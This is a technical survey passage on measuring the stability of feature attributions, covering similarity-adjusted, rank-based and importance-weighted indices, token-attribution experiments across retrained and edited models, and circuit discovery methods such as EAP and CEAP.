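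Training seeds differ from subsamples because every run uses the same data. The proof relies on a noise feature having to be selected by chance twice, on separate halves of the data. If a feature looks important only because of an accident in the training data, every seed may select it, and the probability of two selections can then be as high as q/p instead of (q/p)². Without the square, Markov's inequality gives a bound of q/π. In the example with 1,000 features, this raises the bound from 1 false selection to 31, which is more than the 28 features a run selects on average.

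A high frequency across seeds still rules out a lucky seed as the explanation for a feature, but not an accident in the data. Given the data, runs with different seeds are independent, so a feature that training finds with probability 0.028 will almost never appear in nine runs out of ten. The same applies to the reappearance rates of SAE features, which are also frequencies across seeds.

To restore the bound, researchers can treat training as part of the base selector, because the theory allows randomized selectors. They would train each model on half of the training data with a new seed and then explain it. A hundred such runs would take a lot of compute for most language models, but Shah and Samworth's result needs only two models, trained on separate halves, if researchers keep only the features that both explanations select. The expected number of low-probability features among them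 is then at most q²/p, though the result describes models trained on half as much data as the one in use.

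## Similar features, ranks and weights

The indices in the earlier sections measure only whether two runs selected the same features. They do not account for whether different features carry the same information, how the features were ranked, or how much each one contributed.

### Crediting substitutes

*Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (Zhang, Bien and Taeb, 2025) gives an example from breast cancer data. One model uses the genes H3F3A and IL1RN, and another uses EIF5B and IAPP. The models have no gene in common, so their Jaccard index is zero. But the correlation is 0.974 between H3F3A and EIF5B and 0.994 between IL1RN and IAPP, so the models make very similar predictions. Near-duplicates like these also cause vote splitting in stability selection.

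One remedy is to count near-duplicates as matches. POGR, a 2009 measure for gene lists, counts shared genes plus "related" ones, which are missing from the other list but correlate significantly with at least one gene on it. Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, criticize this kind of counting because many features in a large set can all match the same feature in a small one. If one run selects ten near-copies of a gene and another selects only one of them, every gene has a match and POGR is 1.

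Their own measure limits the credit. For two sets of k₁ and k₂ features that share r of them, the score is

(r + a − E) / (√(k₁k₂) − E),

where a is the number of substitutes and E is the average of r + a for random sets of the same sizes. To find a, take the features that only the first run selected and count how many have a close match among those that only the second run selected. Then do the same in the other direction and keep the smaller count. In a large pool, the run with ten near-copies and the run with one of them would score about 0.32.

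In Kuncheva's ten-feature example, one run selected features 2, 7 and 9, the other selected 3, 7 and 9, and her index was 0.52. Suppose that features 2 and 3 are the words "film" and "movie", and that no other features resemble each other. Then r is 2 and a is 1. Two random sets of three share 0.9 features on average, and they add a substitute match if one contains "film" but not "movie" and the other contains "movie" but not "film". A random set has a 28/120 chance of containing "film" but not "movie", and the same chance of the reverse, so a substitute match occurs in 2 × (28/120)², or 11%, of cases. E is therefore 0.9 + 0.11 = 1.01, and the score is (3 − 1.01)/(3 − 1.01) = 1.

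The higher chance level also lowers the scores of runs that gain nothing from it. If the two runs had disagreed about two unrelated words instead, their score would have fallen from 0.52 to 0.50.

With real data, E depends on which features resemble one another and has no general formula. Bommert and Rahnenführer estimate it from 10,000 random pairs of sets. They also tried three other ways of counting substitutes, which gave almost the same scores for all 16,384 pairs of subsets of seven features and for selections from four real datasets. They recommend the version above because it was the fastest of the four.

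*On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* (Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues, 2020) generalizes Nogueira's measure Φ with a matrix that gives the similarity of every pair of features. To compute the overlap of two runs, the generalized measure compares each feature selected in one run with each feature selected in the other. A pair adds 1 if the two features are the same, and their similarity if they are different. For example, suppose four runs select features 1 and 3, 2 and 3, 1 and 4, and 2 and 4 from a pool of six. Φ is 0, but the generalized measure is 1 if features 1 and 2 are perfect substitutes and so are 3 and 4.

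Sechidis and colleagues argue that measures without such credit systematically underestimate stability. Credit can only add to the raw overlap, so this must be true of the overlap, but it is not always true of the final score. In *Robust Selection Stability Estimation in Correlated Spaces*, Hamer and Dupont describe a case in which the generalized measure fails badly. One run selects four features, including one from a group of perfect copies. The other selects the whole group and three more features, one of which the first run also selected. In each run, the group as a whole accounts for a quarter of the total importance, as does each of the other selected features. They argue that the stability should be 0.5, however large the group is.

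With ten copies and a large pool, Φ is 0.24 and the generalized measure is −4. The generalized measure is negative because it compares the overlap between runs with each run's overlap with itself. In the second run, each of the ten copies matches all ten, so the self-overlap is 103, while the first run's is 4. The mean self-overlap is 53.5, but the overlap between the runs is only 11. Dividing the difference of 42.5 by the mean set size of 8.5 gives 5, and subtracting 5 from 1 gives −4.

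### Who decides what counts as similar?

All of these measures need a table of similarities, and most also need a threshold. Bommert and Rahnenführer use an absolute correlation of 0.9 because researchers in many fields consider that strong. Before any correction for chance, the two models in the breast cancer example would agree fully at this threshold, because both gene pairs count as matches. They would agree by half at 0.98, where only one pair matches, and not at all at 0.995, where neither does.

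Zhang and colleagues avoid the threshold by comparing everything that linear combinations of each set of features can express. If the two gene pairs were otherwise unrelated, the score would be the sum of the squared correlations, 1.94 out of a possible 2. However, the method needs a table of measurements to calculate correlations from, and it assumes that linear combinations are what matters.

The similarities can also come from expert knowledge. Sechidis and colleagues suggest treating two genes as similar if they belong to the same metabolic pathway, even if their activity hardly correlates. A high score then means that the runs select genes from the same pathways.

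Adjusted measures, which give credit for similar features, may be unsuitable for explanations of a trained model, because the model may not treat features that are similar in the data or in meaning as interchangeable. For example, a classifier can rely on "film" and ignore "movie". An explanation that names "movie" is then wrong about this classifier, but an adjusted measure would count it as agreeing with one that names "film". Credit for similar features is better suited to claims about which information predicts the outcome than to claims about which inputs a particular model uses.

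### Order within the list

Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings of t features. It adds up the squared differences between each feature's two ranks, multiplies the sum by 6/(t(t² − 1)), and subtracts the result from 1. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and random rankings score 0 on average.

Suppose two runs rank the 20 tokens of a sentence identically, except that the top three are in reverse order. Both runs have the same top-three set, so any set index that equals 1 for identical sets equals 1 here. Two tokens have each moved two places, so the squared differences add up to 8 and Spearman's correlation is 1 − 48/7,980, or 0.994. Reversing the bottom three instead would also give 0.994, although few readers would notice that change.

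Top-weighted measures give more weight to changes near the top of a ranking. *An Importance Weighted Feature Selection Stability Measure* reviews one of these, the Canberra distance, which divides each feature's difference in rank by the sum of its two ranks and adds up the results. A token that moves from first to third place adds 2/4 to the distance, while one that moves from 18th to 20th adds only 2/38. Dividing the total by its average for random rankings and subtracting the result from 1 gives a stability score. For top-k lists, every feature below the cutoff gets the rank k + 1. If we keep only the top three of the 20 tokens, reversing their order gives a score of 0.48, even though both lists contain the same three tokens.

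Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell's *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* turns each ranking into a set of weights that add up to 1. The feature in place r gets the weight

(1 + 1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/t) / (2t).

With 20 features, this weight is 0.115 for first place, 0.077 for third and 0.026 for last. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the weights in each run are from their average over all runs. It is zero if all rankings are identical. As with the Canberra distance, the stability score is 1 minus the ratio of the divergence to its value for random rankings.

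For the 20 tokens, the measures give these scores:

| Measure | Top three reversed | Bottom three reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the top-three sets | 1 | 1 |
| Spearman | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Canberra, full ranking | 0.86 | 0.985 |
| Jensen–Shannon, full ranking | 0.96 | 0.999 |

The Jensen–Shannon score of 0.96 is less impressive than it looks, because two random rankings of 20 features would score about 0.5, not zero. The correction for chance assumes that random rankings give every feature the same average weight, which is only true over many runs. The error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of runs, so it hardly mattered in Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell's simulations, which used 100 runs.

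The Jensen–Shannon measure also works for ordered top-k lists, but the order then has little influence on the score. In one simulation, all runs selected the same 600 features out of 2,000 but ranked them at random. Kuncheva's index was 1, and the Jensen–Shannon score was slightly above 0.90. The score compares the runs with runs that differ in both membership and order, and in a pool of this size most of that difference is in membership.

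### How much each feature mattered

Two runs can select the same three features but assign them very different importance. Suppose A, B and C account for 80%, 10% and 10% of the total importance in one run, and for 10%, 10% and 80% in the other. Hamer and Dupont's importance-weighted measure counts only the importance that the runs share, which for each feature is the smaller of its two values. Here that is 10% for each feature, or 30% in total, so the score in a large pool is 0.30.

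In general, they scale the importances in each run so that they add up to the mean set size k̄. For two runs, the score is

(shared importance − chance) / (k̄ − chance),

where "chance" is the shared importance one would expect if the features were matched at random. With more runs, they average both the shared importance and the chance term over all pairs. If every run selects the same number of features and gives them equal importance, the result is Kuncheva's index.

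Three of their examples, with 30 runs each, show how much the choice of measure matters:

| What the runs have in common | Φ | Canberra | Importance-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same features, all about equally important, in random order | 1 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Same features, with very different importances from run to run | 1 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Mostly the same features, but the common ones matter little | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.21 |

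The Canberra score is lower in the first row than in the second, although the importances in the first row hardly change. When all features are about equally important, their order is mostly noise, which a rank measure counts as disagreement. In the third row, the 15 most frequently selected features account for only about a quarter of the importance, so the set index mainly reflects agreement about features that the models hardly use.

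The measure depends on how one defines importance. For linear models, Hamer and Dupont use the absolute size of a feature's coefficient. For other classifiers, they find the smallest change in the feature that would flip the decision and treat a smaller change as higher importance. Both definitions discard the direction of the effect. If a word raises the rating in one run and lowers it by the same amount in the next, the measure counts its importance as fully shared.

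It also gives no credit for substitutes, though Hamer and Dupont's later measure does. That measure lets similar features share importance across runs and uses the arrangement that gives the most credit. It gives the intended 0.5 in the case with ten copies. But its score can't fall below zero, so random selections that sometimes overlap score above zero on average. This makes it less suitable for short texts, where chance overlap is large.

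### Large changes in size, small changes in rank

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured changes in size and rank in the same experiment. A random forest used 12 features from census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel kept the trained model fixed and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age range, using three, five or ten ranges with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. SHAP and LIME then explained the predictions for the same 120 people, with the original and the rounded ages.

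Patel reran each explainer on the original data with a different seed to measure its sampling noise. SHAP's score for age changed by more than the noise in all six versions, and the median change was 2.4 to 59 times the noise. LIME's score changed by more than the noise in only two versions, both of which used three age ranges.

Yet the ranking of the features hardly changed. The median Spearman correlation between the original and new rankings was never below 0.979 for either explainer, and the median overlap of the top three features was 100%. With 12 features, a correlation of 0.979 means that the squared differences in rank add up to 6, as happens when one feature moves two places and the two it passes each move one.

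The factor of 59 comes from the version with three equal-width ranges. SHAP's score for age changed by about two percentage points of predicted probability, and the factor is so large partly because SHAP's noise was only 0.04 points. Still, the change was about 5% of the total size of all SHAP scores for a prediction, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking. Age moved by at least one place for 80% of people.

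It is less clear that the changes were a fault, because a different age can rightly get a different score. In the version with three equal-width ranges, the model treated everyone under 41 as 29. Patel proves that SHAP's explanations were the same as if the original model had received these rounded ages, both for the person being explained and for the people SHAP uses for comparison. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, so checking the predictions would have given little warning that the scores had changed. The rank correlation would also have given little warning.

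### Is the difference between two scores real?

In the first section's example, four features score 0.90, 0.41, 0.40 and 0.05. When a new seed swaps the second and third scores, the Jaccard index for the top two features falls to 0.33.

*Fuzzy Jaccard Index* (Petković, Škrlj and colleagues, 2020) reduces this effect by giving features just below the cutoff partial membership in the set. A feature that scores 0.40 when the last selected feature scores 0.41 counts as 0.40/0.41, or 98%, of a member. The index for the two runs is 0.98. Because membership is a ratio of scores, the scores need a meaningful zero. Adding 1 to every score in the example would make even the lowest-scoring feature 74% of a member.

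Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask how far down a ranking one can trust the order. They run the explainer 50 times on the same input and estimate the distribution of each feature's scores. The distance between two features is 1 minus the ratio of the area their distributions share to the total area they cover, which is the Jaccard distance applied to curves. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number for which all of the top k features are at least 0.9 apart.

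That is a strict requirement. If the scores of two features are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a distance of 0.9 puts their means about 2.7 standard deviations apart. If the scores also vary independently, a single run would put the features in the wrong order only about 3% of the time. The threshold is much stricter than necessary for someone who averages all 50 runs, because averages vary about seven times less than single scores.

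Conti and colleagues tested SHAP, LIME and a third method, DiCE, on four tabular datasets. With a random forest, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME for every input in two of the datasets, where SHAP's scores barely changed between runs. In a third dataset, on heart disease, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME for 74% of inputs, and LIME was at least as stable as SHAP for 36%, with ties counted for both. These results depend on the settings, since drawing more samples per run makes any such explainer less noisy and so easier to distinguish from the others.

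They also ask whether the top k features are clearly separate from the rest, regardless of their order within the top k. On data about customers who cancel a service, LIME's top six features passed this test for about 60% of inputs, but its top four passed for only about 30%. A cutoff after the sixth feature would therefore give a more repeatable set than one after the fourth, so the test can help in choosing k.

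### What the reader does with the explanation

The rounding usually left the top three features in Patel's explanations unchanged, but it changed how much weight they gave to age. Whether the explanations were stable therefore depends on whether they are used to identify the top features or to tell people how much their age counted. Every measure in this section depends on a similar assumption about how explanations will be used.

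A plain set index suits a reader who will follow up every feature on a shortlist, such as a biologist with enough money to test 70 genes. An index that gives credit for substitutes is suitable when the reader needs the information but doesn't mind which feature supplies it, though it can mislead someone who plans to intervene, for instance by deleting "movie" to change a rating that depends on "film".

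Spearman's correlation gives a swap between 19th and 20th place the same weight as one between first and second, which makes sense for comparing whole scoring methods but rarely for reading one explanation. The Canberra and Jensen–Shannon scores suit a reader who starts at the top of the list and may not have time to finish it. Importance weighting suits someone who wants to report that one word accounted for half of a rating, as long as another source shows the direction of the effect. The separability test is for a reader who has only one run of the explainer and must decide how much of its ranking to trust.

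## Experiments on token attributions

Researchers test the stability of token attributions by retraining the model, editing the text, or rerunning an explainer that samples at random. The stability scores are hard to compare because the texts range from ten words to several hundred and almost every study uses a different measure.

### Retrained classifiers

In 2021, Zafar and colleagues used only two trained classifiers for each combination of model and dataset. Loncour and colleagues compared up to 100 equally accurate ones, enough to see how explanations are distributed. They generated the explanations with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's output back through the layers, dividing it at each step among the parts that contributed, until every word has a share.

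In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert measure stability by setting one model aside, averaging the other models' scores for each word, and correlating these averages with the scores from the model they set aside. They do this for every model and take the mean. Identical explanations give 1 and random ones about 0. They prefer this measure to a signal-to-noise ratio, which looks at each word separately and so doesn't measure whether whole explanations resemble one another. The correlation also misses some differences, since adding the same amount to every score in one explanation leaves it unchanged.

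Comparing each explanation with an average also gives higher numbers than comparing two models would, because averaging removes most of the noise from one side. If any two explanations correlate at r, each correlates with the average of many others at about √r. A value of 0.7 therefore means two single models correlate at only about 0.5. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, an earlier study from the same group, compared the explanations of 100 models directly and found correlations of 0.15 and 0.42 for two French news texts. Comparison with an average would give about 0.38 and 0.65.

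Loncour and colleagues first trained models on the artificial task of sorting ten-word sentences by whether they contained "John" or "James". All the models reached 100% accuracy, and their explanations were almost perfectly stable, with nearly all the relevance on the name. Shuffling the words of every sentence before training lowered stability only slightly, though the difference was significant in all but one comparison.

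The classes mattered more. When a random word replaced "James", the models could still reach perfect accuracy by checking for "John", but the correlation fell to about 0.7 for sentences without "John". No word in these sentences identifies their class, and LRP can only assign relevance to words that are present.

The largest difference was between two real tasks: telling astrophysics from mathematics abstracts, and telling French news articles from opinion pieces. Loncour and colleagues suspect that the abstracts' more distinctive vocabulary explains the gap. The tasks also differ in language, accuracy (99.8% against about 96%) and average length (148 tokens against 339), so vocabulary is only one possible reason.

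Stability also depends on how much of the model is retrained. Bogaert and colleagues took a 51-word text and kept the top seven words from each of 100 models. These lists contained only ten different words in total when training changed just the final layers, but most of the words in the text when it changed the whole model. Calculating Φ from these counts gives at least 0.65 for the models that differed only in their final layers. Training changed at most the last two layers of the pretrained language model in Zafar's classifiers, so they also shared most of their weights, and full retraining might have produced less agreement.

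Adding noise to a model's weights is a poor substitute for retraining it. Caraker and colleagues ranked tokens by the average attention they received in DistilBERT, a small language model. Rankings from ten copies with noise added to their attention weights had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.96 for rankings from five models fine-tuned with different seeds. The higher figure doesn't show that attention explains the predictions well, because all five models started from the same pretrained attention weights and the average attention a token receives is the same whichever output one wants to explain.

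### Edited texts

In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the models fixed and edited the texts. They swapped neighbouring characters, deleted characters, replaced words with synonyms, deleted words, shuffled nearby words, or translated the text into German and back. Each edit except translation affected 5, 10 or 20% of the characters or words. They applied every edit to 200 texts from each of three datasets: SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews), AG News, and IMDB (full-length film reviews).

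Their explainer was a form of occlusion that deleted each word in turn, instead of masking it, and recorded the probability of the originally predicted class. Explaining a text of n words takes n + 1 queries to the model and no access to its internals.

The average Jaccard index between the top five words before and after an edit was 0.60 for RoBERTa and 0.62 for BERT, two classifiers with little more than 100 million parameters each. It was 0.85 for Llama 8B and 0.89 for Llama 70B. The top word changed in 47% of cases for the two small classifiers and in 12.5% for the four large models. BERT and RoBERTa kept the same label at least 98% of the time, so checking their predictions would not have revealed these changes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the large models also have a different architecture, so the experiment can't show whether size or architecture caused the difference.

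They also tried LIME on 180 edited SST-2 cases with BERT. LIME's top word changed in 74% of cases and occlusion's in 59%, and the top-five Jaccard indices were 0.51 and 0.55. They conclude that the instability comes from the type of model and not from the explainer. That conclusion is too strong, because this comparison included none of the large models, and some of LIME's extra changes may come from its own sampling. A study of chest X-rays, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, also weakens it by showing that the network with the most stable explanations, out of three, depended on the attribution method.

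### Sampling noise and generative models

Sampling noise in the explainer, which Patel measured on tabular data, can be a serious problem for long texts. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) applied LIME to pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens. With the default of 5,000 random variants per report, the explanations changed from run to run. They became repeatable only at about 50,000 variants, which took minutes per report instead of seconds.

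Generative models add further noise when they choose words at random. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines how this affects Shapley values, the game-theoretic scores that SHAP approximates. The score for a part of the prompt is the average change in the model's output when that part is added to each combination of the other parts. The scores should add up to the total effect of the prompt, but they no longer do if the model answers the same combination differently each time.

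Storing the answer to each combination and reusing it restores the correct total. It also reduces the number of model calls, for example from 10,240 to 1,024 for a prompt with ten parts. But each score stays just as noisy, because the formula for one part uses each combination only once and so depends on as many random answers as before. Averaging several answers per combination reduces the noise. Anyone measuring stability should also clear the stored answers between runs, or the runs will agree simply because they share them.

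In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) duplicated, paraphrased and reordered parts of prompts, mainly for GPT-2, and compared explanations only where the output stayed the same. They scored whole units, such as an instruction or a retrieved passage, instead of tokens. Removing one unit at a time gave stable rankings, with a Spearman correlation of 0.81 and a top-five overlap of 0.83. But in one example, this method put 92% of the weight on the question, because the model can't answer without it. Such an explanation will be very stable, but it doesn't show which passage supplied the answer.

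The overlap of 0.83 is also less impressive than it looks, because prompts have few units. If a prompt has eight units, two top-five sets chosen at random share 63% of their members on average.

RISE, the method Sengupta and colleagues propose, scores each unit by the information it adds to the rest of the prompt. Its Spearman correlation was only 0.31. They call this expected, since RISE deliberately moves credit away from repeated content. But duplicating the decisive passage gives both copies a score of zero, because each adds nothing to the other. Their claim that redundant additions leave all the original scores unchanged therefore can't be true of the duplicated passage. A low correlation also doesn't show whether the scores changed because of repeated content or because of noise.

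### Do the scores compare across datasets?

For BERT, Zhang and colleagues report a top-five Jaccard index of 0.71 on SST-2 and 0.49 on IMDB. Part of this gap comes from text length. Zafar and colleagues count an average of 19 words per text in SST-2 and 227 in IMDB. Two random sets of five words have a mean Jaccard index of 0.16 in a 19-word text and 0.01 in a 227-word text.

The last two columns below are a recalculation, not figures from the study. They convert each average Jaccard index J into a shared fraction, 2J/(1 + J), and apply Kuncheva's correction with the average text length:

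| Model | Jaccard, SST-2 | Jaccard, IMDB | Corrected, SST-2 | Corrected, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Llama 8B | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Llama 70B | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The corrected values are probably somewhat too high, especially for SST-2. Converting an average Jaccard index overstates the average shared fraction, and sentences shorter than 19 words have more chance overlap than the correction subtracts. AG News is missing because neither study reports the length of its texts.

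For BERT, the gap between the datasets shrinks from 0.23 to 0.13. For most of the large models, SST-2's small lead disappears. The gap between small and large models remains, as expected, because all six models explained the same texts. Comparing models on one dataset is therefore much safer than comparing datasets.

Length also affects the scores in ways this correction doesn't remove. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, the mildest word-level edits change 5% of the words, rounded down, so a sentence with fewer than 20 words stays unchanged and gets a perfect score. This favours SST-2. Long texts also tend to have more words with nearly equal attributions, and Conti and colleagues point out that near-ties limit stability even for a faithful method.

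Some measures have the same chance level for texts of any length. With random scores, two of Zafar's top-25% sets share a quarter of their words on average. The correlation with the mean explanation averages zero for random scores, although a single random correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.33 for a ten-word text and 0.05 for a 339-word text.

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) compared the important tokens in ten prompts before and after a trivial addition to the end of each prompt. The index was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. Ten prompts are too few to rank the models, and the index expected by chance also differed between models if they had different numbers of important tokens.

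### Agreement that has nothing to do with training

Kuncheva's correction ignores that real explainers favour some words over others. For a headline about a fall in Nokia's share price, Zafar's trained classifier and an untrained one selected the same eight tokens, including the comma and the full stop. Kuncheva's index is 1 for this pair, although the untrained classifier's final layers had learned nothing about sentiment.

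Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, measured such preferences directly. They trained classifiers on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so that no token or position could help predict the label, and recorded which token each explainer scored highest. Saliency usually had the strongest preference for certain positions, such as the start of the text. Some other methods had weaker position preferences but chose full stops more often than commas. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) found that, in ordinary sentences, punctuation and stop words such as "the" each made up 10% of top-five selections.

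Suppose a method ranks the first of 20 tokens highest in half of all texts, and otherwise picks one of the other 19 at random. Two of its explanations will have the same top token 26% of the time, compared with 5% under the uniform assumption. A preference for rare words would raise agreement in the same way.

The words with the highest average relevance tended to be at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. This pattern may account for some of the 0.7 that Loncour and colleagues found for sentences without "John". For such sentences, the true chance level may be closer to 0.7 than to zero.

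Zhang and colleagues' results for large models may include a similar effect. If several words tie for the highest score, their rule selects the leftmost. When a model is almost certain of its answer, deleting any single word may leave the recorded probability unchanged, so all the words tie and the first is selected both before and after the edit. The large models kept their advantage when Zhang and colleagues looked only at texts whose label had stayed the same, but that check doesn't exclude ties.

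A stricter baseline is the overlap with a model that hasn't learned the task. The table applies this to the averages from Zafar and colleagues. The last two columns are again a recalculation. One subtracts the overlap of random sets, and the other subtracts the overlap between a trained and an untrained classifier:

| Method | Jaccard, both trained | Jaccard, trained and untrained | Corrected for random sets | Corrected for untrained model |
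|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.75 | −0.04 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

SmoothGrad averages saliency over noisy copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. Saliency looks like the most stable method under the uniform correction, but only SHAP keeps most of its score under the stricter one. The numbers are rough because they are calculated from averages, but rounding is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

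A score near zero doesn't prove that saliency doesn't depend on the model. The untrained classifiers kept their pretrained language model, which may already pick out informative words, and the trained classifiers may rightly rely on the same words. Randomizing every layer would avoid subtracting this knowledge, but it would also give a weaker baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two tests. One randomizes a model layer by layer, which helps locate the source of the agreement, and the other trains a model on shuffled labels. An explanation should change in both tests, but a method can pass them and still be useless. A baseline also needs more than one randomized model, since Kamp and colleagues found that position preferences vary with the seed.

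Another baseline is the explanation of a different output for the same text. If a classifier sorts biographies into 28 professions, the words that support "nurse" should differ from those that support "architect". This baseline doesn't work with only two classes, because whatever raises the probability of "positive" lowers that of "negative" by the same amount. Ranking the words by absolute score therefore gives the same order for both.

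To test for position preferences in natural text, Kamp and colleagues joined three sentences that each described a cause and put them in all six orders. Without a position preference, the strongest evidence for a classifier that detects causal statements should be in the first, second and third sentence equally often. BERT's explanations showed a slight preference for the last sentence.

### Matching words after an edit

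Comparing explanations of two versions of a text requires deciding which words correspond. Suppose an edit changes "film" to "movie", and the explainer ranks that word first in both versions. Matching by spelling counts this as a change in the explanation, while matching by position doesn't. But if an edit deletes the first word of the text, every later word shifts, and matching by position pairs the wrong words.

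Zhang and colleagues' formula for a change of top word compares positions. This could explain why the small classifiers' top word changed in 83% of cases after word deletion and 69% after shuffling, but in only about 3% after synonym replacement, which doesn't change positions. Back-translation can also move words, yet the top word changed just as rarely, perhaps because many texts came back nearly unchanged.

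The deletion results would still be hard to interpret if words were matched by spelling. The edits removed about one word in ten on average, so they would delete the top word in about 10% of cases even if the explainer ranked all the other words exactly as before. The large models' 20% rate after word deletion may therefore include many unavoidable changes.

When researchers make the edits themselves, they can record which word replaced which. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) does this for single-word substitutions, then gives partial credit according to how close the two words are in meaning. Without this credit, some standard measures are so sensitive that a harmless substitution looks like a failure of the explainer. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024) also warns of the opposite error, in which a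 very coarse measure can make a fragile explainer look robust.

Matching a word only with its replacement is safer than counting any synonym as a match. If "movie" replaces "film", the two words have the same role in the sentence, so the explainer should treat them alike unless the model treats them differently. This reasoning doesn't apply to other occurrences of "movie" in the text.

Insertions and longer rewrites need a sequence alignment. *XU-RS* (2026) compares prompts with and without a medical test result by aligning their shared text and padding the gaps. This works when most of the wording is unchanged. After a free paraphrase, comparing phrases or sentences may make more sense. Kamp and colleagues note that explainers that select different tokens often select them from the same phrase.

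Scores for larger units are not always more stable than token scores. *More Than Words* (2021) retrained classifiers and compared sentence scores with token scores. Sentences had the higher median Jaccard index on film reviews and medical texts, but tokens did on a Wikipedia dataset. Larger units also leave fewer items to choose from. If a review has only four sentences, its top 25% is a single sentence, and the Jaccard index can only be 0 or 1.

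Stability measures that don't require a top-k set still need matching words, and they can also depend on the scale of the attribution scores. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) tests explanations of a generative model by rewording sentences from active to passive and by adding noise to the vectors that represent the tokens. For the noise test, it reports the average standard deviation of each token's score. Dividing all of a method's scores by ten would make it look ten times as stable, so this number is only comparable between methods whose scores share a scale.

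### A measure for highlighted words

Most token explanations reach the reader as a few highlighted words, so the overlap of top-k sets is the natural thing to measure. The best baseline is the overlap with randomized models on the same text:

(o − b) / (k − b),

where o is the average overlap between explanations that should agree, and b is the average overlap between explanations from trained and randomized models. For an edited text, b compares the trained model's explanation of the original with a randomized model's explanation of the edited version. Words without a counterpart drop out of both versions before the top k are chosen, and the number of dropped words belongs next to the score.

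Suppose k is 5 in a 20-word sentence, retrained models share four words with each other on average, and trained models share three with randomized ones. The score is (4 − 3)/(5 − 3) = 0.5. Kuncheva's index would be 0.73, because it subtracts only the 1.25 words that random sets share on average. The randomized-model baseline is stricter because it also accounts for any preference for punctuation, early positions or rare words that doesn't depend on training. It needs no separate correction for length, because both overlaps come from the same text.

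If trained and randomized models agree almost completely on a text, k − b is close to zero and the score becomes very unstable. Summing o − b and k − b over all texts and then dividing once is better. For heat maps that shade every word, correlation with the mean explanation is more suitable, but it also needs a baseline from randomized models.

If an explainer samples at random, researchers should first increase the number of samples until two runs on the same text and model select nearly the same words. Otherwise, they may attribute a low score to retraining or editing when the explainer's noise caused it.

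## Experiments on circuits and attribution graphs

When researchers compare explanations of a text before and after an edit, they have to decide which words in the two versions correspond. Circuits avoid this problem because a fixed model has the same connections whatever the prompt. Circuits are also less likely to overlap by chance. GPT-2 small, a common model in circuit experiments, has 32,491 connections, so two random circuits of 20 connections would share a connection only about 1% of the time. It is harder to decide how to compare circuits of different sizes and which prompts count as the same task.

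### From patching to a circuit

Getting exact scores means patching each connection, that is, swapping its signal for the one from a contrasting prompt. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 pairs of prompts, this would take about 65 million passes through the model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores for one pair of prompts from just three passes:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record how much each connection's signal differs between them.
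2. Work backwards through the model once to get the gradients, which show how fast the output changes with each signal.
3. Multiply each difference by its gradient.

Averaging over all pairs and applying a cutoff then gives the circuit, as with exact scores.

A gradient taken at a single point can be misleading, so a refinement called EAP-IG averages it over many points on the way from one prompt to the other. Wu and colleagues found a remaining flaw and proposed a new method, CEAP. In their example, the input moves from one prompt to the other in three equal steps:

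| | Change in signal at each step | Gradient at each step | True effect | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection A | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| Connection B | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

EAP-IG multiplies A's total change, 5/3, by its average gradient, 2/3. This gives A credit for the middle step, when the output did not respond to it, and ranks A above B. CEAP multiplies the change by the gradient within each step and adds up the results. Wu and colleagues prove that if the output is a sum of separate contributions, CEAP always gets the order right, while EAP-IG can get it wrong. In a real model, later layers mix the contributions, so the proof is only a partial guarantee.

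### Bootstrap samples, new prompts and paraphrases

Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for GPT-2 small on two tasks. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's score was often about half its mean, and with EAP it often exceeded the mean. An average over 1,000 prompts is still fairly precise, since a standard deviation equal to the mean gives a standard error of about 3% of the mean. But as with the breast cancer genes, small errors can change which connections fall just above the cutoff.

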